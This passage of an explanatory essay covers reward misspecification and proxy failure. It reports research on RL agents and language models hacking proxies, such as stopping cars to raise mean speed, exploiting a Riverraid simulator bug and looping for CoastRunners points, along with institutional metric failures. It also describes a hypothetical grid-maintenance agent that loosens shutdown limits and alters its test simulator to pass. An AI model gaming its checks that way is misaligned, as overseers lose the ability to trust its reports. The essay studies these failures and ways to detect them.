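Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt provided early experimental evidence on how failures change as optimizers get stronger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained AI agents in four simulations, using nine proxies that each differed from the true reward in a known way. The table shows with which proxies larger neural networks earned a lower true reward than smaller ones.

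| Simulation | Proxies that failed | Proxies that did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalized lane changes too little; used mean speed instead of commute time; measured speed only near a merge | Penalized acceleration too little |
| COVID policy | Left out political cost | Gave health too little weight |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | None | Gave smooth movement too little weight; penalized shooting |
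| Insulin treatment | Used health risk instead of cost | None |

They mainly varied the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. They also trained agents for longer in Riverraid, let cars control their acceleration more precisely, and gave the COVID agent better information by testing more of the population.

Whether a proxy fails can depend on how the agent becomes more capable. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm when only the network grew. But with longer training, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. A designer who tested only larger networks would have missed this failure.

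In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size, and the agent usually began to behave in a qualitatively different way at the same point. The fifth failure, which involved insulin, was gradual. Pan and his co-authors call the sudden changes phase transitions.

In the paper's main traffic example, cars try to join a busy highway from a side road. An AI agent controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, but the proxy reward is mean speed. Agents with smaller neural networks let their cars merge, which slows the highway slightly. Agents with larger ones stop their cars on the side road so that the highway traffic never has to slow down. This raises the mean speed, but it also lengthens the average commute because the cars on the side road are stuck.

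An invented example shows how mean speed and average journey time can both rise. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway, one is waiting to join, and each has 3 kilometers to go. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 90 kilometers an hour and arrive in 2 minutes. If it waits, the other 19 travel at 100 and arrive in 1.8 minutes. Counting the stopped car as 0, the mean speed is 95. But if that car waits for an hour before driving its 3 kilometers, the average journey takes about 4.8 minutes. However long the car waits, it pulls the mean speed only 5 kilometers an hour below that of the moving cars, but its wait can raise the average journey time without limit.

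The same example shows why a small gain in skill can change an agent's behavior abruptly. Stopping the car raises mean speed only if the other 19 can then exceed about 94.7 kilometers an hour. An agent that can get them to 94 scores higher by letting the car merge, while one that can get them to 95 scores higher by stopping it. A chart of the weaker agents' results would show good commutes and no sign that a slightly better agent would stop the car.

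Two of the failures depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed social distancing earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political cost of acting early. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units, though a rich patient might be willing to pay for more.

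A proxy that the table lists as harmless produced the strangest behavior. It rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level while the simulation continued, so it survived without shooting. A designer would not have expected this from the proxy alone, because the bug was in the simulator.

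Pan and his co-authors also tested whether a detector could spot bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. At best, a detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks, so a designer would need to know in advance which detector suited the failure.

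### What later work has added

The experiment used small simulations, and its nine proxies are not a random sample of the metrics people use. Four of the nine failed suddenly, so such failures do happen, but we can't tell from this how common they are elsewhere. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, makes the stronger claim that the gap between proxy and true reward often appears in a sharp phase transition. It cites an earlier study of Atari games for this, so the survey adds little evidence about other settings.

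The broader finding that capable systems exploit incomplete rewards has better support. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple safety tests from 2017 for language models and found that further reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures on them. The paper concludes that these failures are a structural result of optimizing proxies with capable models, rather than of particular training choices. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites several recent studies as evidence that hacking becomes more strategic as models improve.

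The claim that sudden failures come with little warning needs more revision. If the method in *SimHack* works for many different training runs, developers could predict roughly when a familiar kind of hacking will become common. They may also be able to catch it earlier by monitoring the model's internal activity. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used simple classifiers to read this activity as a model wrote, and found that signs of hacking often appeared there before they appeared in the final answer. The pattern differed between models, and the experiments covered only one benchmark and a few model families. Neither method has yet been shown to reveal a kind of hacking that nobody has seen before.

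### How much information would a safe reward need?

Marklund and colleagues calculated a minimum for how much information a reward must contain about what the designer wants if it is to rule out every failure, including those the designer can't predict. They accept that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after finding it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

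Their result applies to a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy $\hat r$ for the true reward $r^*$. If the agent's average true reward is to reach a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{v} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\right]$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $v$ is a baseline, the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary reward function plus half its standard deviation. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest attainability of any outcome. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$, respectively.

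Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The bracket is then

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33$$

Dividing by one millionth gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits.

To see where the million comes from, suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups, and the designer must write the reward knowing that the agent will be able to reach only one group, but not which one. In each group, 1 percent of outcomes are good, so an arbitrary reward would rank a good outcome highest in about 1 percent of the groups. Raising that to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group. Because the groups are independent, information about one doesn't help with the others, so the designer needs a million times as much information as for a single group. Marklund and colleagues compare this to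 a contingency plan, which has to list enough good outcomes that at least one will be possible.

2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. A person who chooses the better of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices, which a large company could collect. If attainability were one in a trillion, the designer would need at least 2.3 trillion choices, or about 290 from every person alive. The baseline matters much less, since halving it adds only about half a bit to the bracket.

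Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be far higher. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. They suggest that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each requiring terabytes of data, to rule out all behavior of this kind.

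The terabyte figure is the weakest part of this estimate, which depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If half of all terabyte-long records described an acceptable future, identifying an acceptable one would take only about one bit. The estimate reaches terabytes per outcome only if good outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

### Does the bound survive if the agent can generalize?

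The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people dislike one outcome reveals nothing about any other, however similar. A system could learn that parents object to losing the school orchestra and be no better at predicting whether they would object to losing the choir. People and machine-learning systems regularly use what they learn about one case to judge similar ones, so this assumption makes the designer's task look harder than it is.

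Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it by dividing outcomes into cells. Rewards are independent across cells but identical within each one, so the agent can learn about a whole cell from a single example. The same formula applies, except that $p$ becomes the chance that the agent can reach some part of a given cell.

They argue that grouping similar outcomes into cells may not help much. Suppose the world has no randomness and similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible. If the agent can't reach one outcome in a cell, it can't reach any of them, so the whole cell is as hard to reach as a single outcome. The bound in the example would stay at 2.3 million bits.

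That conclusion depends heavily on the outcomes in a cell being either all possible or all impossible. Suppose instead that each of a cell's million outcomes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is then about 63 percent, and the bound falls to under 4 bits. Neither extreme is realistic, but many things people care about seem closer to the independent case. For example, an agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact record of every voltage on the grid next year, but it could keep the power on in many slightly different ways.

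The bound also concerns the total information in the proxy, whatever its source. The text that trains a language model contains far more than 2.3 million bits, and some of it is about what people value. Barnett's evidence that GPT-4 makes sensible judgments suggests that models extract much of this information. But a strong optimizer is likely to find outcomes unlike any that people have written about, and nobody has measured how much of the information applies to those.

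A further assumption is that the designer specifies the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues note that the agent could instead ask questions as it learns. The designer would then have to judge only the outcomes that turn out to be possible, but this works only if she judges them before they happen.

### What people can predict

The direction of a failure is often easier to predict than its exact form. Someone could have predicted that a system rewarded for the number of smiles would make each smile small, even without imagining smiles the size of molecules. It helps to ask which omitted attributes the optimizer could give up most easily, since the people affected may value those attributes enormously.

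For example, a school could make time for test practice by cutting either music lessons or an hour of free reading. If parents would protest about losing music but wouldn't notice the loss of free reading, the school will probably cut free reading first. The traffic case is similar. Delaying a few cars on the side road lowered mean speed only slightly and let many others go faster, so anyone looking for a sacrifice with little effect on the metric could have found this one.

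In the experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, some kinds of proxy error also seemed more dangerous than others. Larger networks got a lower true reward with only one of the four proxies that merely gave an attribute the wrong weight, but with four of the five that used a different quantity or measured only part of the area. Nine proxies are weak evidence, but the results suggest checking what a metric leaves out before adjusting its weights.

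This approach works only for attributes that somebody has thought of. It would not have revealed the bug that stopped the Riverraid plane, and the traffic failure looks more obvious now than it would have beforehand.

The average size of the loss can be more predictable than its form. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that answers got worse along smooth curves as optimization against a reward model continued. Such curves are compatible with sudden changes in behavior. Suppose a thousand schools face growing pressure to raise their scores, and each abruptly drops a subject when the pressure reaches a certain threshold. If the thresholds are spread out across schools, the average loss rises smoothly. The education ministry could extend the curve to estimate next year's loss, but could not tell from it whether the schools were dropping music or science.

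## What happened when institutions and platforms pursued incomplete metrics?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt could compute the true reward in their simulations, but in a school or a company, usually nobody records what the metric omits. The most informative studies are therefore those that found a way to observe it. Several of them test a 1991 prediction by two economists about what happens when pay rewards only part of a job.

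### Why a fixed wage can be the best incentive

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they could tie pay to results, because most jobs combine several tasks that compete for the worker's attention. A bonus for one task makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the others. An employer who can't measure a task can encourage it only by weakening the rewards for the tasks that compete with it.

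One of their examples is a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which a test measures, or on higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. If the test measures her effort on basic skills perfectly, their formula for the best reward simplifies to

$$\alpha = B_1 - k B_2$$

Here $\alpha$ is what the school pays for an extra unit of effort on basic skills. $B_1$ is the value of that unit, $B_2$ is the value of a unit of effort on thinking skills, and $k$ is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. The payment should equal the value of the extra effort minus the value of the effort it displaces.

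If $k$ is 0.5 and both kinds of effort are worth 1 per unit, the best reward is 0.5. If thinking skills are worth 3 instead, the best reward is $-0.5$, which means penalizing high scores. But teachers could easily lower their pupils' scores to avoid the penalty, so the school should offer no reward. If the two tasks help each other, as when planning a good lesson on fractions makes it easier to teach reasoning, $k$ is negative, and the school should pay more than the basic skills alone are worth.

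In another example, a homeowner considers offering her builder a bonus for finishing on time. She can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her without them. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours and doesn't care how he divides them, so on a fixed wage he is willing to divide them as she asks. If she offers even a small bonus, every hour he spends on details costs him money, so he spends none on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

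This result is so stark because the builder treats all his hours as interchangeable. It also depends on him doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If he did nothing for a fixed wage, the homeowner would have to choose between a rushed job and no job.

Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus doesn't draw the first worker away from unmeasured tasks. Or they can let the worker own the asset whose value the metric omits. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, which gave them a strong incentive to sell, but they also bore the loss if they let the restaurant decline. Managers of company-owned restaurants bore no such loss and typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

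### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested the prediction in five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and fitting components. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but checked no more than 5 percent of the products and kept no record of who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to a worker.

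After a baseline period, every worker spent one period with a bonus of about 40 percent of base pay for output above a target, and another with only a letter of encouragement. Half of them got the bonus first. The table compares the bonus period with the letter period.

| Workers' usual pay | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
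| Piece rate (pay per unit) | +3.7% | Not statistically significant |

The workers traded quality for quantity, as the theory predicts, but the figures don't show that the factories were worse off. Suppose a worker makes 100 units an hour and 1 is defective. With the average changes in the table, she would make about 116, of which 2 would be defective, so the number of good units would rise from 99 to 114. That number would fall only if more than about 16 percent had been defective to begin with. Whether the trade was bad depends on what a defect costs, and a faulty alarm can cost far more than the labor that went into it.

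In the published version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again report a significant trade-off between quantity and quality only for workers on a flat wage. They argue that the bonus changed little for piece-rate workers because those workers already had a reason to produce as much as they could. In their model, however, piece-rate workers also put less effort into quality even before the bonus. These workers may already have been trading quality for quantity, in which case an experiment that adds a bonus would miss most of the harm. The two groups could also differ in other ways, because the factories chose their own pay systems.

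### Report cards for nursing homes

In 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, began publishing quality scores for nursing homes. One score was the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities. Government inspectors also checked each home on roughly 190 points and issued a citation for each one that fell below the minimum standard. The published scores didn't cover many of those points, so the citations provide information about attributes the scores left out.

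Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after public reporting of nursing home quality began, quality improved on the reported measures and worsened on the unreported ones. She found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, in which people shift effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones.

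In a separate analysis of 5,434 nursing homes, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found that the 1,035 nonprofit homes responded just as strongly as the for-profit ones. Lu compared reported with unreported measures as the policy took effect, using the earlier release of scores in six pilot states. Nonprofits that got more of their revenue from donations were more likely to do worse on the unreported measures. A published score can therefore produce this pattern without a profit motive, as long as the score matters to the people in charge.

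Lu warns against concluding that overall quality fell, because nobody knows how much each aspect of quality matters. If the published ones matter most to residents' health, the homes may have used their limited resources better than before. In the terms of the website example, the exchange rate could have been above 1. In testimony to a US Senate committee (*Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*, 2023), Lu described the neglect of undisclosed quality as "teaching to the test" but still supported publishing the information. Other research found that the policy generally made little difference to quality, though homes with more competitors improved more.

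The inspectors' list also still included the unreported points. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes improve for inspections and then immediately drop nearly all of the improvements, although the resulting ratings still help distinguish better homes from worse ones. Citations may therefore miss declines that a home can fix for a few days, and they don't cover anything that inspectors don't check, such as whether anyone stops to talk to a lonely resident.

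### When the unmeasured work did not suffer

Rewarding teachers for test scores in some subjects does not always harm learning in others. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment in rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 randomly chosen schools could earn bonuses for better results in mathematics and language, and 100 schools without bonuses served as the comparison. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

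In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, $k$ was probably negative here, because a child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook. Many of the schools probably also had unused capacity. Teachers with bonuses reported giving more homework and extra classes, which need not take time from another subject. The study doesn't rule out losses in things that no exam covered, such as the desire to read, but it shows that a bonus for one subject can improve learning in an unrewarded one.

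Observation can also protect unrewarded work. Hong and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, where managers could observe the quality of each worker's products. A bonus for output did no detectable harm to quality. They also describe a study in which an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports on time. The referees worked faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. Their reports to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

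Earlier tests of the theory produced mixed results, and Hong and colleagues think this is partly because participants knew that someone could see their unrewarded work. If so, a metric can safely omit an attribute for years because a supervisor monitors that attribute, then become harmful when the supervisor leaves or has too much to monitor.

### Health spending as a measure of need

In the factories, harm followed when people responded to a new incentive, but an American health-care algorithm did harm even though nobody was trying to raise its proxy. Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to refer the neediest patients to a program of extra care. It chose patients by their expected costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured the harm in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*.

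Sicker patients do cost more on average, but costs also depend on whether a patient gets treated. At the same level of illness, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the program, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the referral threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

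The ranking was wrong from the first day, even though patients weren't inflating their bills to get into the program and the software only sorted a list. Limiting how hard anyone pursued the metric would therefore have done little for the patients the ranking passed over.

### What watch time left out

YouTube replaced one incomplete metric with a better one that still left out a great deal. It used to recommend videos largely by how often people clicked on them. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), a paper by engineers at YouTube's parent company, Google, explains that ranking by clicks promotes videos with misleading titles that viewers don't finish. In 2012 YouTube began to favor videos that kept people watching. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, according to *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, the company's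 head of engineering for recommendations. The company accepted this loss because it thought watch time better reflected what viewers wanted. It also set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

Watch time doesn't measure whether people were glad they watched. A four-minute video that shows someone how to fix a tap gets less watch time than a rambling half-hour video on the same repair. Watch time also doesn't measure whether a video is true or how it affects people other than the viewer.

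YouTube later accounted for some of what its metric had left out. It asked samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time", and trained a model to predict ratings for viewers who hadn't answered. From 2019 it also recommended fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or that spread harmful misinformation. The company reported that Americans then spent 70 percent less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to.

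These figures come from YouTube, which had reason to show that its changes worked. They show that the company found watch time inadequate, but not how much harm the metric had done. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) examined the common accusation that the recommendations drew ordinary viewers towards extremism, using the browsing records of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most of the viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views about race or gender, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. The study began after the 2019 changes, so it can't show what the recommendations did before then.

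The evidence about Twitter is better because researchers could compare its ranking with an alternative for the same person at the same moment. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked about 800 users in February 2023 to install a browser extension. The extension collected the posts that Twitter's ranking had selected for each user based on predicted engagement, such as likes and replies, and the posts that a chronological feed would have shown. The users then rated posts from both feeds.

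Of the political posts the ranking selected, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side. In the chronological feed, the shares were 52 and 38 percent. Users said the selected posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts the ranking chose.

Across all posts, however, users slightly preferred the ranked feed. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people wanted to see in general, but a poor one for political posts, which people often reply to because they're annoyed. When Milli and colleagues ranked the posts by users' stated preferences instead, the feed contained less anger and hostility but may also have shown people more posts from their own side. Their study covers a couple of weeks and measures immediate reactions, so it can't show whether the ranking changed anyone's politics.

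### A target of twice as many pull requests

Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI tools to double productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

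The company reached its target after ten months. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Monthly spending per developer on the main AI tool grew much faster, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. They submitted more new features and bug fixes, not just more routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues also found that output changed little at the date of the announcement. It rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, although two stricter methods gave much smaller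 and less certain effects.

The burden fell on code review, which the target didn't count. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

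The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Combined with the growth in volume, these figures imply that people commented on more pull requests in total than before. But the number of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11 for every 100 opened in the baseline period to about 99 for every 100 opened in that same period. The amount of unreviewed code can therefore grow about ninefold without anyone working less carefully than before.

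Other signs of quality stayed flat. The share of pull requests that were merged and later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss security problems, outages and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The merge rate is even less informative, because laxer review also raises it.

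It is also unclear how much of the shift the target caused. AI tools make code easy to write whether or not anyone counts pull requests, and a company without a target might have run short of reviewers too. But the target did not measure review, so managers who watched only the number of merged pull requests would have seen it double, with no sign that nearly a third of the changes were reaching customers without human review.

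### How general is the pattern?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* that these cases are examples of a much broader pattern. In their theory, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. If the proxy is imperfect, agents who raise it without serving the goal do better than agents who don't, which creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. The agents needn't be people or understand what they are doing. The theory covers the Hanoi rat bounty, drugs that trigger the brain's reward signals without providing anything of value, and peacock tails that attract mates at the expense of survival.

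In *Dynamic Diversity Is the Answer to Proxy Failure*, one of the commentaries published with the article, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that a varied and changing population of agents can limit proxy failure. The biological examples raise a different problem, because evolution has no goals. A ministry can say what it wanted from its schools and whether it got it, but a peacock's tail is a failure only if someone decides that mate choice is for producing birds that survive well. The biological examples may show that similar pressures exist in nature, but they are weak evidence about how often institutions fail.

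The claim also describes a pressure that other forces can offset. In Andhra Pradesh, the rewarded subjects seem to have helped the unrewarded ones, and in one Chinese factory, managers could see who was doing careless work. Both cases fit John and colleagues' view that proxy failure is an inherent risk, not a certainty. But a theory that allows for either outcome needs an account of how often each occurs, and famous failures can't provide one, because people remember the metrics that go wrong. Researchers would have to choose a large set of metrics before knowing how they had turned out, then measure what each one leaves out.

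## What happens when AI systems are trained on incomplete metrics?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an AI agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it scored 20 percent more than human players.

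The game counted the points correctly, so the error was structural. But one game can't show how much a proxy can usually be optimized before performance on the real goal declines, or how quickly it declines after that. Measuring this requires a real goal that researchers can score as easily as the proxy, and a way to increase the optimization pressure in steps.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first systematic measurements of this kind for language models. Checking at every stage whether optimization against a reward model has improved a language model's answers would take a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true goal.

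The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these labeled pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized language models against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

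Two formulas describe the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the original language model, and the subscripts stand for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the model's original and optimized behavior. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much each unit of distance improves the answers before the losses set in, and $\beta$ reflects how fast those losses grow. Gao and colleagues estimated both from the data. The second formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

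For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers. The table uses invented coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which is 2.5 here and takes about 1,400 answers to reach. It returns to zero at twice that distance, which would take about 200 billion. A developer who used best-of-$n$ with these coefficients would waste a lot of computing power long before making the answers worse than the original ones. Halving $\beta$ would double both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak.

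Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to results they had already seen.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could move further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a general rule, and in the simulations by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, larger networks sometimes went through phase transitions that smaller ones didn't reach.

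The distance $d$ also isn't a universal measure of optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning changed the model's behavior much more than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe with one method may not be safe with the other.

### Which defect caused the fall?

Gao and colleagues think that noise in the proxy mainly affects $\alpha$. As with the ministry's 1,000 teaching plans, normally distributed noise that is independent of the goal can't explain a fall. They attribute the fall, and so $\beta$, mostly to extremal failure. As optimization continues, answers become less like those the proxy learned from, and its ratings become less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

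"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also suggests that the proxy can be seen as failing to depend on features that matter, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But the experiment did not remove any attribute from the proxy, which received the same answers as the gold model and learned to predict the same preferences. Its mistakes became less harmful with more parameters and more data, as one would expect if they came from limits to supervision. By contrast, counting the points in CoastRunners more accurately would have changed nothing. Almost any error would count as an omission if the term covered everything a small reward model has failed to learn.

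The fall fits lack of adaptivity too, because the proxy stayed fixed while the answers changed. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers stopped $k$ times at equal distances to collect new judgments and train a new reward model. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score under reinforcement learning is higher by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

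This would reduce the losses they attribute to extremal failure but leave those from noise unchanged. This is a calculated result, and they didn't run the experiment.

The synthetic gold standard can't reveal the gold model's own errors. If the gold model scores confident answers higher even when they are false, a language model that learns to give such answers will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study and compare it to the simulated claw that only seemed to grasp the ball. The quality people actually want in the answers could start to fall much earlier than the gold score. They also warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

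### Newer versions of the experiment

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to match people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold model, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results about twice as closely as a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The paper also tested a correction that discouraged long answers. This changed how much quality the models achieved at a given KL divergence, but they still overoptimized, perhaps even more than before, so excessive length did not fully explain the problem.

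Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. They first derived a ceiling on the gain in gold score:

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The lower of the two limits determines the ceiling. If $K$ is small, the model can't move far enough to find much better answers. A small $M$ means the data don't show which answers are better, however far the model can move.

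Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any level of selection. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$.

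Either way, the returns from more data shrink rapidly. If $p$ is 0.5 and $K$ is not the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only 40 percent. Doubling the ceiling from its level at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

Aouad and colleagues focus on the height of the peak, so their result doesn't show how much damage follows if optimization continues. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model on the proxy, and their gold standard was again a reward model. In their theory, each answer's gold score is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and there are no separate attributes that a proxy could leave out. Since this simple model fits so well, a shortage of comparisons may be enough to explain how high the peak is.

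### The GPT-4o rollback

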